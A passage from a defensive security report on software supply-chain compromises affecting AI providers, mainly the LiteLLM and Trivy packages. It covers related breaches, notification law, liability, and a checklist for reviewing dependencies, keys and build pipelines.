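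LiteLLM's official container image was safe because it pinned its dependencies and didn't use the compromised PyPI packages. The hosted service and copies installed from the GitHub source were also safe. Two providers running the same gateway could therefore have fared differently, depending on whether they had downloaded the official image or built their own that morning.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

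LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, and most news coverage repeated this. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), however, a user first reported them 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine came 2 hours 32 minutes after it. Integrity360, a security company, puts the quarantine later still, at 13:38 UTC.

| Account | Upload to quarantine | Downloads of the malicious versions |
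|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| Integrity360 | 2 hours 59 minutes | Not given |

PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine. If LiteLLM's figure were right, PyPI would have blocked the packages more than half an hour before anyone reported them. Most of the gap between FutureSearch's and PyPI's download totals comes from the different lengths of time they cover, because FutureSearch's averages about 1,020 downloads a minute and PyPI's about 780.

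One build system can download a package many times, so neither total shows how many machines were infected. PyPI used its total to estimate how many people install LiteLLM without pinning a version. The package normally has roughly 1,700 installations a minute, so 780 downloads of the newest version suggest that between 40% and 50% of installations took whatever version was latest.

A provider checking whether it was affected would miss nearly two hours of downloads if it searched its build logs for only the first 40 minutes. LiteLLM tells users to check from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, but the community-written log-searching scripts on the same page stop at 12:44 UTC by default. A provider that changed only the date in a script would have missed any build that started in roughly the last half hour before the quarantine.

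### The August dataset

In August 2026, CloudSEK published a searchable list of organisations whose data it had found among files the attackers captured. Its press release headline cites more than 2,500 organisations "potentially impacted" and 434,000 software pipelines (CloudSEK, 2026). CPO Magazine repeated both numbers in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations*.

CloudSEK told The Hacker News that the second number counts captured files and transfers of stolen data, and that one file corresponds roughly to one run of a job. A pipeline that runs 50 times a day could therefore account for 50 files a day. According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, the security company Hudson Rock separately examined the raw archive and found 433,909 files. Of these, 118,829 were records from build machines that Hudson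 Rock could tie to 2,488 business domains.

SOCRadar's lower total of 2,188 organisations (sometimes rounded to 2,100) comes from the set of records it analysed. It attributes the difference to how many records identify an owner. It rated 56% of its matches as high confidence, but even these show only that a file came from the organisation's systems. Volkswagen, for example, appears with 2,242 pipeline runs and no exposed secrets.

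SOCRadar found that 2,085 of its 2,188 organisations already had files in the collection before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions came out. The earliest file dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attackers moved the Trivy tags. Most of what the press called the LiteLLM breach was therefore theft through Trivy. At most 103 of these organisations could be in the dataset because of LiteLLM alone. The dataset may understate LiteLLM's share, though, because it seems to consist largely of files from build pipelines, and LiteLLM also runs on ordinary servers and developers' computers.

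The two companies also disagree about what happened to the stolen credentials. CPO Magazine reports that CloudSEK found no evidence of them circulating on criminal marketplaces, whereas SOCRadar saw a broker advertising the data on Telegram. The FBI had warned in July that criminals would probably use the credentials long after the theft, so providers could still be at risk even if CloudSEK is right.

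### From a stolen credential to customer data

Mercor recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. At the end of March, it confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data. The gang said this included 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2026).

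Soon after the breach, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and lawyers filed a class action involving more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

In April it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected people on 25 June after the company completed its investigation, attributes the breach to the LiteLLM malware. The notice is good evidence for the cause, although it describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", a description that fits Trivy instead. Mercor hasn't publicly explained how the malware led to the breach. SANS Internet Storm Center mentions a report that the intruders got in with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a private-network service. That would be consistent with the malware, which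 collected many kinds of credentials, but Mercor has not confirmed it.

The company also describes much less damage than the gang does. Mercor (2026) says that only a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that the effect on customers' information was very limited. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since even 40,000 people would be less than 1% of five million.

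The European Commission's breach gives a clearer view of the path from a credential to other people's data, though it came through Trivy and didn't involve LiteLLM. The Commission had received the malicious version of Trivy through its normal software updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reconstructed what followed:

1. On 19 March, the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's AWS accounts. The key had management rights over other accounts too.
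2. The same day, they ran a tool that looks for further credentials and tests whether they work.
3. They used the stolen key to create a new access key for an existing user, which would make their activity harder to notice.
4. They copied about 92 GB of compressed data from the account, which supported public websites.
5. On 24 March, the Commission's security staff received alerts about unusual activity and network traffic. The next day the Commission disabled the keys.
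6. On 28 March, an extortion group published the data.

The data related to up to 71 clients of the Commission's web-hosting service, including at least 29 other EU bodies. It contained names, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files of outgoing email. Most were automatic notices, but some bounced messages could include text that members of the public had typed into a website. Neither they nor the hosting clients had chosen to use Trivy.

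### Which controls would have broken the chain

| Step in the attack | Control | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers kept their access to Trivy after 1 March | Revoking all the old credentials at once | Yes, if the team had found them all |
| Pipelines ran the altered scanner | Pinning it by hash | Yes, except for some older pins |
| The scanner read LiteLLM's PyPI token | Isolated build jobs | Yes |
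| Attackers used the token on 24 March | Short-lived publishing credentials | Yes, against later use of a stolen token |
| Users installed the new versions | A lock file | Yes, unless they updated it during the attack |
| The malware sent credentials out | Limits on outbound connections | Probably for LiteLLM, less surely for Trivy |
| Attackers used the stolen credentials | Narrow permissions | Partly |

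Trivy users needed a stricter form of pinning than LiteLLM users. The attackers published LiteLLM's malicious code under new version numbers, so pinning to an older version was enough to avoid it. With trivy-action, they altered existing versions, so pipelines pinned to almost any version number still ran the malicious code. Pinning to the commit hash of a safe version would have prevented this, because a commit hash is computed from the code itself and can't be reassigned to different code.

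Pinning trivy-action by hash did not fully protect teams using copies from before 9 April 2025, because the hash covered only trivy-action itself and those copies fetched setup-trivy by tag. A clean trivy-action could therefore download a malicious setup-trivy. Checking signatures would have been a weaker defence than pinning. The attackers made Trivy's own release system build version 0.69.4, and the advisory's list of malicious images includes a signature for it, so a simple check might well have passed.

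Isolating the build jobs looks like the most useful change LiteLLM could have made. A scanner needs to read the software it checks, but it doesn't need permission to publish it. If the scan had run in a separate environment without the PyPI token, LiteLLM could have installed the malicious Trivy without losing control of its releases. Isolation also works without knowing in advance which tool will be compromised.

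FutureSearch argues that Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature, would have prevented the attack. A project using it stores no token. Instead, the build platform proves to PyPI which pipeline is running, and PyPI issues a credential that soon expires. A thief who took one on 19 March couldn't have used it on the 24th. But LiteLLM ran every step in the same environment. If that environment had also been allowed to request publishing credentials, malicious code in the scanner might have requested one and published immediately, so the feature is fully effective only when jobs are isolated. LiteLLM also couldn't simply have switched it on, because its pipeline ran on CircleCI, which PyPI doesn't list as a supported platform.

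Limiting outbound traffic to a list of permitted addresses would probably have blocked the LiteLLM malware, because a gateway needs to reach only the model companies and a few other services. The malware sent its data to two newly registered domains, one resembling LiteLLM's name and the other that of the security company Checkmarx. A list of forbidden addresses wouldn't have helped, since nobody yet knew to forbid these domains. If the Trivy malware couldn't reach the attackers' server, it tried to create a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and upload the stolen data there. Many build jobs need to reach GitHub, but this method required a token with wider rights than GitHub gives a job by default, so narrower tokens would have closed this route.

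Short-lived cloud credentials would have given the Commission only limited protection, because the attackers started using their key on the day they stole it. With the right permissions, an attacker can create a second, permanent key within an hour. CERT-EU recommends limiting what pipeline credentials can do and blocking sensitive operations across the whole organisation. The attackers could have done much less with a pipeline key that couldn't create other keys or read the websites' data.

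PyPI also recommends that developers wait a few days before installing new releases, which would have kept both LiteLLM versions out.

### What LiteLLM changed

LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced its credentials and brought in Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It compared its previous 20 PyPI releases with the source code and found no sign of tampering. It also deleted about 6,000 open branches (parallel copies of the code) to give attackers fewer places to interfere.

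LiteLLM 1.83.0, released on 30 March, was the first version from a rebuilt pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff planned to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so that the scanner no longer runs in the same environment as the publishing credentials. PyPI confirms that LiteLLM has adopted Trusted Publishers. The company also pinned the GitHub tools its pipeline uses, began pinning those on CircleCI, and planned to wait before adopting new versions of other packages.

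These changes make it harder to publish a malicious LiteLLM release, but they don't change the version requirements of the 2,054 packages that would have allowed one. The maintainers of those packages have to change the requirements themselves, and application developers still need their own lock files.

LiteLLM now also signs its container images. The attackers did not tamper with the official image in March, so signing guards against a different attack, such as someone using stolen credentials to replace an image. Users can download the public key for checking these signatures using either a release tag or a commit hash. LiteLLM recommends the hash, because the tag is safe only if the rules protecting it stop people from moving it.

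## By what routes does an upstream failure reach customer data?

A flaw in a library or a break-in at a supplier harms a provider's customers only if someone can then read or change their data, or if they lose access to it. That usually happens by one of five routes:

| Route | Conditions | What ends the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of an authorised identity | A service accepts the attacker as a user or program with permission to read the data | Withdrawing the permission or fixing the identity check |
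| Reading plaintext in memory | The attacker controls a program that handles the data, or its machine, while the data is there | Removing the attacker |
| Theft of stored credentials | The failed component can read a credential, which still works when the attacker uses it | Replacing the credential |
| Later decryption of recorded data | Someone copied the ciphertext, the encryption becomes breakable, and the contents are still sensitive | Nothing, once the copy exists |
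| Loss of access | The key, key service or identity system is unavailable for longer than cached keys last | Restoring the service, if the key survives |

Storm-0558 misused an authorised identity when it used forged tokens to read government email. An attacker who reads memory can see only the data that passes through it during the break-in and any data that the cached data keys can decrypt.

Stolen credentials can cause damage in other systems long after the break-in ends. A provider that deleted the malicious LiteLLM release but kept its old passwords was still exposed. Loss of access can also occur without an attacker.

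### Three conditions for harm

When there is an intruder, a failed component exposes customer data if three conditions hold together:

1. The attacker can reach the flaw (R), for example by uploading a file that the faulty code reads.
2. The component has privilege (P), meaning that it handles plaintext or holds a credential that leads to some.
3. The window (W) is long enough for the attacker to use that privilege before someone removes them or replaces the credential.

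The probability of harm is then

Pr(R) × Pr(P given R) × Pr(W given R and P).

Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would be a mistake, because they may not be independent. Suppose a provider has 50 components, of which 10 are reachable from outside and 10 hold customers' credentials. If these properties were unrelated, about two components would have both (50 × 0.2 × 0.2). But gateways and tool servers receive outside input and hold credentials because their function requires them to, so as many as 10 components could have both.

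The model also covers only one component at a time. A reviewer might have ranked the scanner Trivy as harmless because it held no customer data, but it could read the token that let attackers publish LiteLLM. To trace such a path, the reviewer has to reapply the conditions at each step, because a credential stolen in one system determines what the attacker can reach next.

The model treats a leaked email address and a leaked medical file as equal harms. It also doesn't fit recorded traffic, which an attacker can decrypt long after losing access, or outages, which start to cause harm when they last longer than the cached keys.

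### One gateway and 200 tenants

Suppose an AI provider has 200 business customers, or tenants, and its LLM gateway also fetches their stored files. An attacker controls the gateway for one hour, during which 30 tenants use the product. The damage depends on how the gateway gets permission to open the files:

| | One shared credential | A short-lived credential for each tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants whose stored files the attacker can open | 200 | 30 |
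| Tenants whose new prompts the attacker can read | 30 | 30 |
| When access to the files ends | When someone replaces the credential | When the credentials expire, perhaps 15 minutes after the attacker's removal |

Separate credentials protect the archives of the 170 inactive tenants but can't protect the prompts of the 30 active ones, because the gateway has to read those prompts.

The lower figure depends on how the gateway obtains each credential. If the gateway only has to send a tenant's number, the attacker can request all 200 credentials within minutes. To prevent this, the service that issues them must require proof that the tenant is present, such as a signed token from a logged-in user's session. But then nobody can open a file when that service is down, and an attacker who took it over could reach every tenant.

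Short-lived credentials also help less as the break-in goes on. If each tenant has a 15% chance of being active in any hour, independently of other hours, the number exposed after n hours is

200 × (1 − 0.85^n).

That gives 30 tenants after one hour, 96 after four and 196 after a day. The real number would probably rise more slowly, because the same tenants tend to return hour after hour. An intruder who stayed for a week would still reach most tenants.

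### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens, which are credentials that let one application act inside another. With these tokens, Drift could work with its customers' records in Salesforce, a widely used system for sales and customer support. Notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* describe how an attacker got hold of the tokens:

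1. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and added a guest user.
2. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.
3. From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts.

SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that the attackers could move from GitHub to AWS because Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, so its AWS environment was only as secure as its GitHub account. Drift's customers had a similar dependency without realising it. Most of them probably saw Drift as an approved Salesforce app, but anyone who broke into Salesloft's cloud could also get into their Salesforce accounts.

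More than 700 organisations lost data, according to SC Media. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker searched the stolen records for AWS keys, passwords and Snowflake access tokens, so the attacker was using one set of stolen credentials to look for more.

Cloudflare was one of the victims, and it dates the attacker's first login to its Salesforce account to 12 August (Cloudflare, 2025). After spending several days learning how the account was organised, the attacker needed only 3 minutes 22 seconds on 17 August to copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases.

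The cases contained contact details and whatever customers had typed, but the attacker didn't get attached files. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send passwords or keys, but some had pasted them in. The company found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of them. An AI provider that had pasted a token into a case could have lost it even if the provider had never bought Drift.

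Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August and notified Cloudflare on the 23rd. Cloudflare notified its own affected customers on 2 September.

Salesloft first said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues added that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email product and used them to read email in very few Google Workspace accounts. The search-software company Elastic received no notice that the breach had affected it, but investigated anyway and found one exposed email account. A provider that uses a breached supplier should therefore check its own logs without waiting for a notice.

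### Mixpanel, November 2025

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used the website for its API product. Mixpanel says in *Our response to a recent security incident* that it detected a text-message phishing campaign on 8 November 2025. It ended all active sessions for the affected accounts and reset every employee's password, so the attacker was probably using a legitimate login.

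OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) adds that Mixpanel learned on 9 November that an attacker had exported a dataset. Mixpanel told OpenAI it was investigating, but OpenAI doesn't say when. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI published its notice the next day.

The dataset could include users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, and user or organisation IDs. It contained no prompts, responses, passwords or API keys. The main danger was phishing, because an attacker who knows someone's OpenAI account ID can write a more convincing fake message.

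OpenAI's first notice about the Mixpanel breach referred only to API users. On 19 December, OpenAI clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the API website. It said it had notified them along with everyone else. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers.

Encrypting stored conversations made no difference here, because Mixpanel held different data. A provider that examines only the systems that handle prompts would miss analytics tools and support desks, which may hold every customer's name and address.

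### Axios, March 2026

Axios is a JavaScript library for making web requests. On 31 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of it, which stayed online for three hours, according to CPO Magazine. An automated job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran one of them.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says the job had access to the certificate that identifies ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and other Mac apps as genuine. An attacker who stole the certificate could have made a fake ChatGPT app look as if it came from OpenAI. Anyone who installed the fake would have typed their prompts into the attacker's app.

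OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably didn't get the certificate, partly because of when the malicious code ran and when the job loaded the certificate. In the model's terms, the flaw was reachable and the job had privilege, but the window was probably too short or came at the wrong time. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software. It published its notice on 10 April.

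The company traced the incident to a misconfigured job that used a movable tag instead of a fixed commit hash and had no minimum age for new packages. A one-day minimum would have kept out a package that was online for three hours.

OpenAI didn't fully revoke the old certificate until 8 May, because doing so sooner could have stopped people from installing its apps or opening them for the first time. Until then, it blocked new apps signed with the certificate from passing notarization, Apple's check on apps distributed outside its store, so Macs wouldn't open a newly signed fake unless the user overrode the warning.

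The number of Axios users affected is unclear. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines, and that Wiz saw the malicious version run in 3% of affected environments.

OpenAI had a similar incident before it had finished fixing the weaknesses. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 13 May, reports that malware from another JavaScript project reached two employees' computers and stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories they could open. Those repositories also contained signing certificates, so Mac users had to update their OpenAI apps again by 12 June. OpenAI had begun requiring a minimum package age after Axios, but the two computers didn't have the new settings yet. Again, it found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data.

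### The notice from supplier to regulator

| Incident | Start of the count | Notice to the company | Notice to its customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, at Cloudflare | Attacker copied the cases, 17 August | After 6 days | After 16 days |
| Mixpanel, at OpenAI | Mixpanel learned of the export, 9 November | Data handed over after 16 days; date of first warning unknown | After 17 days |
| Axios, at OpenAI | Malicious code ran, 31 March | Date of discovery unknown | After 10 days |

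The counts start from different kinds of events, so they aren't a fair way to rank the companies. In the Mixpanel case, though, nearly all the known delay came before OpenAI had the data.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets deadlines for reporting breaches of personal data. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a law firm uploads clients' contracts to an AI application, the firm is normally the controller and the application provider is its processor. The model company and the cloud host are subprocessors.

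Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a processor must tell the controller about a breach "without undue delay". The article doesn't set a deadline in hours for this, though contracts often do. The controller then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Guidance from European regulators generally treats a controller as aware once its processor has informed it.

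Delays in reporting a breach can add up along the chain. If a cloud host takes three days to tell the AI provider, the provider takes three days to tell the law firm, and the firm uses its full 72 hours, the regulator hears after nine days. Each company might still have met its legal duty, depending on whether its delay was justified. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72 hours to 96 and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so companies should check which version is in force.

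An early warning can also leave it unclear when the 72 hours begin. OpenAI was probably the controller for the account details that Mixpanel held. A supplier's notice that it is investigating might not establish that personal data has leaked, but receiving a copy of the stolen dataset does.

### When encryption removes the duty to tell individuals

Under Article 34, a controller must also tell the people concerned if a breach is likely to put their rights at high risk. It is exempt if it had made the affected data unintelligible to anyone without permission to read it, such as by encrypting it, or if it has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

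Suppose a thief copies an AI provider's backup. The files are encrypted with AES-256 and the master key stays in the KMS, so the thief can't read them, and the law firm probably doesn't have to tell its clients. It may not have to notify the regulator either, if it has another copy of the files and the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must still keep an internal record of the breach.

The exemption doesn't help when the attacker used an authorised identity or read plaintext in memory, even if the provider encrypts all data at rest. If credentials are stolen, the controller needs to know whether the thief could have used any of them to call Decrypt. Short-lived credentials and complete KMS logs make that easier to establish.

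Regulators' guidance tells controllers to reassess the risk from a past theft of encrypted data if someone later compromises the key or finds a weakness in the encryption. For example, a customer whose data keys were wrapped with RSA would have to reconsider an old theft if factoring large numbers became practical.

The GDPR counts accidental loss and destruction of personal data as breaches, even when the data is encrypted. If the only key to a hospital's records were deleted, the hospital, as controller, could have to give notice even though nobody had read them.

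### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the makers of software and connected devices. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms. A manufacturer must report any flaw in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the deadlines, which run from when the manufacturer becomes aware:

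| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the fuller notification |

Manufacturers report through one online platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must also inform affected users, according to the law's text on EUR-Lex, but the law sets no deadline in hours for this. An AI provider that installs a commercial gateway is one of those users, so it should hear from the gateway's maker even if no personal data has leaked yet.

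The EU's Cyber Resilience Act mostly doesn't cover hosted services. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that, under the Commission's guidance, the law covers an app that a user installs but generally not a web application that people reach only through a browser. The law also covers the manufacturer's own remote processing if the installed product needs it to perform one of its functions. A desktop AI editor and its servers could therefore be covered, while a browser-only contract search tool probably isn't.

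If the new rules had applied in March 2026, they would probably have covered the Axios incident, because ChatGPT Desktop is an installed app and severe incidents include those that could lead to malicious code running on users' systems. OpenAI would have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of finding out. The rules would probably not have sped up the Drift or Mixpanel notices, because both companies provided hosted services.

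It is harder to judge when a flaw in a third-party component must be reported. NCSC Ireland tells manufacturers to report such a flaw once they confirm that it affects their product. The Commission's guidance, as Addleshaw Goddard summarises it, requires a report only if attackers have exploited the flaw in the manufacturer's own product. On that reading, the maker of a desktop AI app wouldn't have to report a flaw in its copy of OpenSSL just because attackers had used it against someone else.

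For now, the law does less for the people who maintain those components. Manufacturers' duty to report flaws to a component's maintainer starts on 11 December 2027, as do the duties of "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that support open-source projects. The platform doesn't accept voluntary reports yet, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But they apply only from December 2027, and open-source stewards are exempt.

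### Who bears the loss

Cloud and AI contracts commonly limit a supplier's total liability to about what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profit. This limit can be far lower than the cost of a breach.

Suppose an AI provider pays a hosting company $60,000 a year and has 200 tenants that each pay it $20,000 a year. A breach at the host exposes the data of all 200, and the provider spends $2 million on investigators, lawyers and notices. If every contract caps liability at 12 months' fees, the provider can recover at most $60,000 from the host, or 3% of what it spent, while its tenants could claim up to $4 million from it. A leak of confidential contracts could still cost any one tenant far more than the $20,000 it could recover.

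The GDPR makes a processor fully liable to the controller if its subprocessor fails to protect the data, so the provider can't simply refer its tenants to the host. People whose data leaked can also claim compensation from a controller or processor responsible for the harm, and a liability limit agreed between two companies doesn't restrict those claims.

An upstream vendor usually compensates an AI provider for an outage with a credit against its monthly bill. A 10% credit on a $5,000 bill is $500, however many customers the provider lost that day. The provider usually gets nothing for a flaw in a free package such as OpenSSL or Axios, because open-source licences typically disclaim liability as far as the law allows.

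Companies sometimes accept responsibility in public. Cloudflare wrote of its compromised tools that "we own the consequences", but it didn't promise to compensate customers. Large customers can often negotiate a higher liability limit for data breaches. A small provider that buys on standard terms usually can't, so it needs insurance or enough cash to cover losses above the limit.

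## What does a periodic review of these dependencies check?

Contracts recover little of a loss, so a provider has good reason to look for weak dependencies before they fail. In a periodic review, someone lists the dependencies, ranks them, checks the highest-ranked ones closely, and records what needs fixing, by whom and by when.

### Building the inventory

The first list is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The current baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 other organisations. It has 17 data fields, up from seven in 2021, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*. The fields include each component's name, version, producer and hash. The 2021 baseline covered only top-level dependencies, but an SBOM should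 now also include transitive ones. It should also show whether a missing value is unknown or deliberately withheld.

The baseline creates no legal duty, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. US agencies can choose whether to require one, according to Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*.

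CISA also recommends a new SBOM for every build. If a provider keeps each build's SBOM and records when that build was running, it can find out with one search whether it was running LiteLLM 1.82.7 on the morning of 24 March, should an investigator ask. A quarterly list isn't enough, because the package could have been added and removed between two reviews.

Recent research doesn't support the claim in CISA's guidance that recipients can now expect SBOM data to be accurate because the tools have improved. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six SBOM tools on 3,287 software projects. Agreement between tools on which packages a project contained averaged only 8% to 13%, depending on the programming language. The problems remained in a repeat test a year later with newer versions of the tools. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann,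 Krane and colleagues, 2026) compared the ways a component can get into software with what popular tools detect, and found that no tool covered them all.

This matters because CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't on the list. With tools this inconsistent, a component's absence is weak evidence. A signature on the SBOM shows who wrote the list and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the list is complete. A provider can run two tools on each finished container and investigate the differences. It should also record the tools' versions, because Wang and colleagues found that a tool's output often differs from that of its earlier releases. It should run the tools without access to any credentials, because one of the SBOM tools that Reichmann and colleagues tested is Trivy, the scanner that attackers hijacked in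 March.

A cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM) lists algorithms, protocols, certificates and keys. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to CBOM* separates the algorithms a library "implements" from those an application "uses". OpenSSL implements many algorithms that a given provider never calls, so reviewing every algorithm in OpenSSL would produce many false alarms.

A text search has the same weakness. Hess (2025), in *Advancing Cryptographic Transparency*, searched OpenSSL's source code for one name of the P-256 curve and found 164 matches. The curve also appears there under two other names, and configuration settings can determine whether an application uses it. The US government hasn't yet published minimum content requirements for CBOMs. Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems* reports that a White House executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing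 the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, gives CISA 270 days to do so. The deadline is therefore 19 March 2027.

The provider also needs a list of its keys and certificates. Section 9.2 of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (SP 800-57 Part 1) requires an organisation to record each certificate at creation, with an owner and contact details, because forgotten certificates expire and cause outages. The list should also show which data depends on each master key, since the KMS doesn't track that.

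The last list is the published list of subprocessors. It may be out of date, so it is worth comparing with the company's invoices and the outside addresses its servers contact. A supplier that appears in either but not on the list may be receiving customer data without the customers' knowledge.

### Ranking by privilege and reach

These lists can run to thousands of entries. To decide which ones deserve attention, the reviewer considers each component's privilege and its reach, meaning how many customers an attacker who controlled it could affect. Credentials complicate the ranking, as Trivy's access to LiteLLM's publishing token showed. One way to handle this is:

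1. Give rank 1 to every component that handles many customers' plaintext or can decrypt their files. Give rank 2 to those that hold a few customers' data or only contact details, and rank 3 to the rest.
2. For each component, list the credentials it can read and the software it can alter.
3. If any of these leads to a component with a higher rank, raise the first component to that rank.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no rank changes.

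A security scanner starts at rank 3. If it can read the token used to publish the provider's LLM gateway, it moves up to rank 1, the same rank as the gateway. If all build jobs share one environment, every tool in that environment moves up too. Running the scanner in a separate job without the token returns it to rank 3, which gives the reviewer less to check and makes an attack harder.

### Checking the key management service

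For each important key, the reviewer compares the programs that are allowed to use it with those that have actually used it. On AWS, the reviewer reads the key policy, the identity policies and the grants, then searches several months of logs. Unused permissions are candidates for removal, but it is safer to ask their owners first because some belong to rare jobs, such as restoring a yearly backup. A provider that removed one of those might not notice until it needed the backup.

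Checking rotation takes more than confirming that the setting is on. The reviewer should find the oldest key version that still protects live data and compare its age with the provider's policy. Section 5.3.6 of SP 800-57 suggests these limits as rough guides:

| Key | Encrypting or signing | Decrypting afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Master key that wraps a fairly small number of keys | Up to 2 years | Up to 3 more years |
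| Master key that wraps very large numbers of keys in a short time | About a day or a week | Up to 3 more years |
| Data key for smaller volumes | Up to 2 years | Up to 3 more years |
| Private signing key | 1 to 3 years | Does not apply |

Under these limits, a master key has a total life of at most five years, so a provider that stores a contract for seven years has to re-encrypt the contract's data key under a newer master key at least once. A provider that wraps 10 million data keys a day arguably falls in the second row, in which case it would have to replace its master key every week instead of every year.

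NIST may soon drop these time limits for stored data. A draft revision, NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), instead limits how many keys a master key may wrap, and lets the owner keep that master key for decryption as long as the data is needed. The draft's table gives no number, so each organisation would have to choose one. Barker and Barker (2025) invited comments on their draft until February 2026. NIST's *News & Updates* doesn't list a final version among its notices from late June to late October, so auditors are probably still using the older time limits.

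For deletion protection, the reviewer looks for keys that are disabled or scheduled for deletion, checks how long the waiting period is, and confirms that alerts go to people outside the account that holds the keys. If the provider imported its own key material, someone should try restoring the backup copy in a test account.

The reviewer can compare the KMS log with the application's records to look for unusual activity. Suppose customers opened 1.2 million files in a quarter, and cached data keys served 35% of those requests. The log should then show about 780,000 Decrypt calls. If it shows 910,000, the reviewer has to explain the extra 130,000, which might come from restarted servers with empty caches or from an intruder.

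A revocation test shows whether withdrawing a key works as promised. The provider should run it in a sandbox, with invented data and a separate key:

1. Upload several files, wait until no data keys remain in memory, and open half of the files so that the application caches their keys.
2. Withdraw permission to use the master key and note the time.
3. Try the unopened files, which should fail at once.
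4. Try the opened files every few minutes and record when each one fails.
5. Try search, exports and backups too, because each may keep its own cache.
6. Restore permission and confirm that everything opens again.

### Checking libraries

The reviewer lists the version and end-of-support date of every cryptographic library, and flags any that will lose support within six months to allow time to plan the upgrade. The list has to include the duplicate copies that packages bring into each container, which CISA recommends listing separately when their details differ. For customers who require FIPS validation, the reviewer also compares the module's version with the one on an active certificate.

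A reviewer can check which algorithms are in use by connecting from a production server to each model provider and key management service and recording the algorithms negotiated. This shows whether any connection has silently fallen back to an older algorithm.

### Checking orchestration tools and build pipelines

Most of these checks work best as small experiments, since a setting may not have the effect its owner expects:

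| Item | Test |
|---|---|
| Cluster version | Compare it with the versions that still receive fixes. The Kubernetes project supports each one for about 14 months |
| Roles | List every account that can read Secrets, create Pods or request tokens, and ask its owner why it needs to |
| Token lifetimes | Take a token from a running Pod and read its expiry time |
| Image signatures | Try to start an unsigned image in a test cluster, which should refuse it |
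| Pinned dependencies | Build the same source code twice, a week apart, and compare the two SBOMs |
| Secrets in build pipelines | List the names of the secrets that each job can read |

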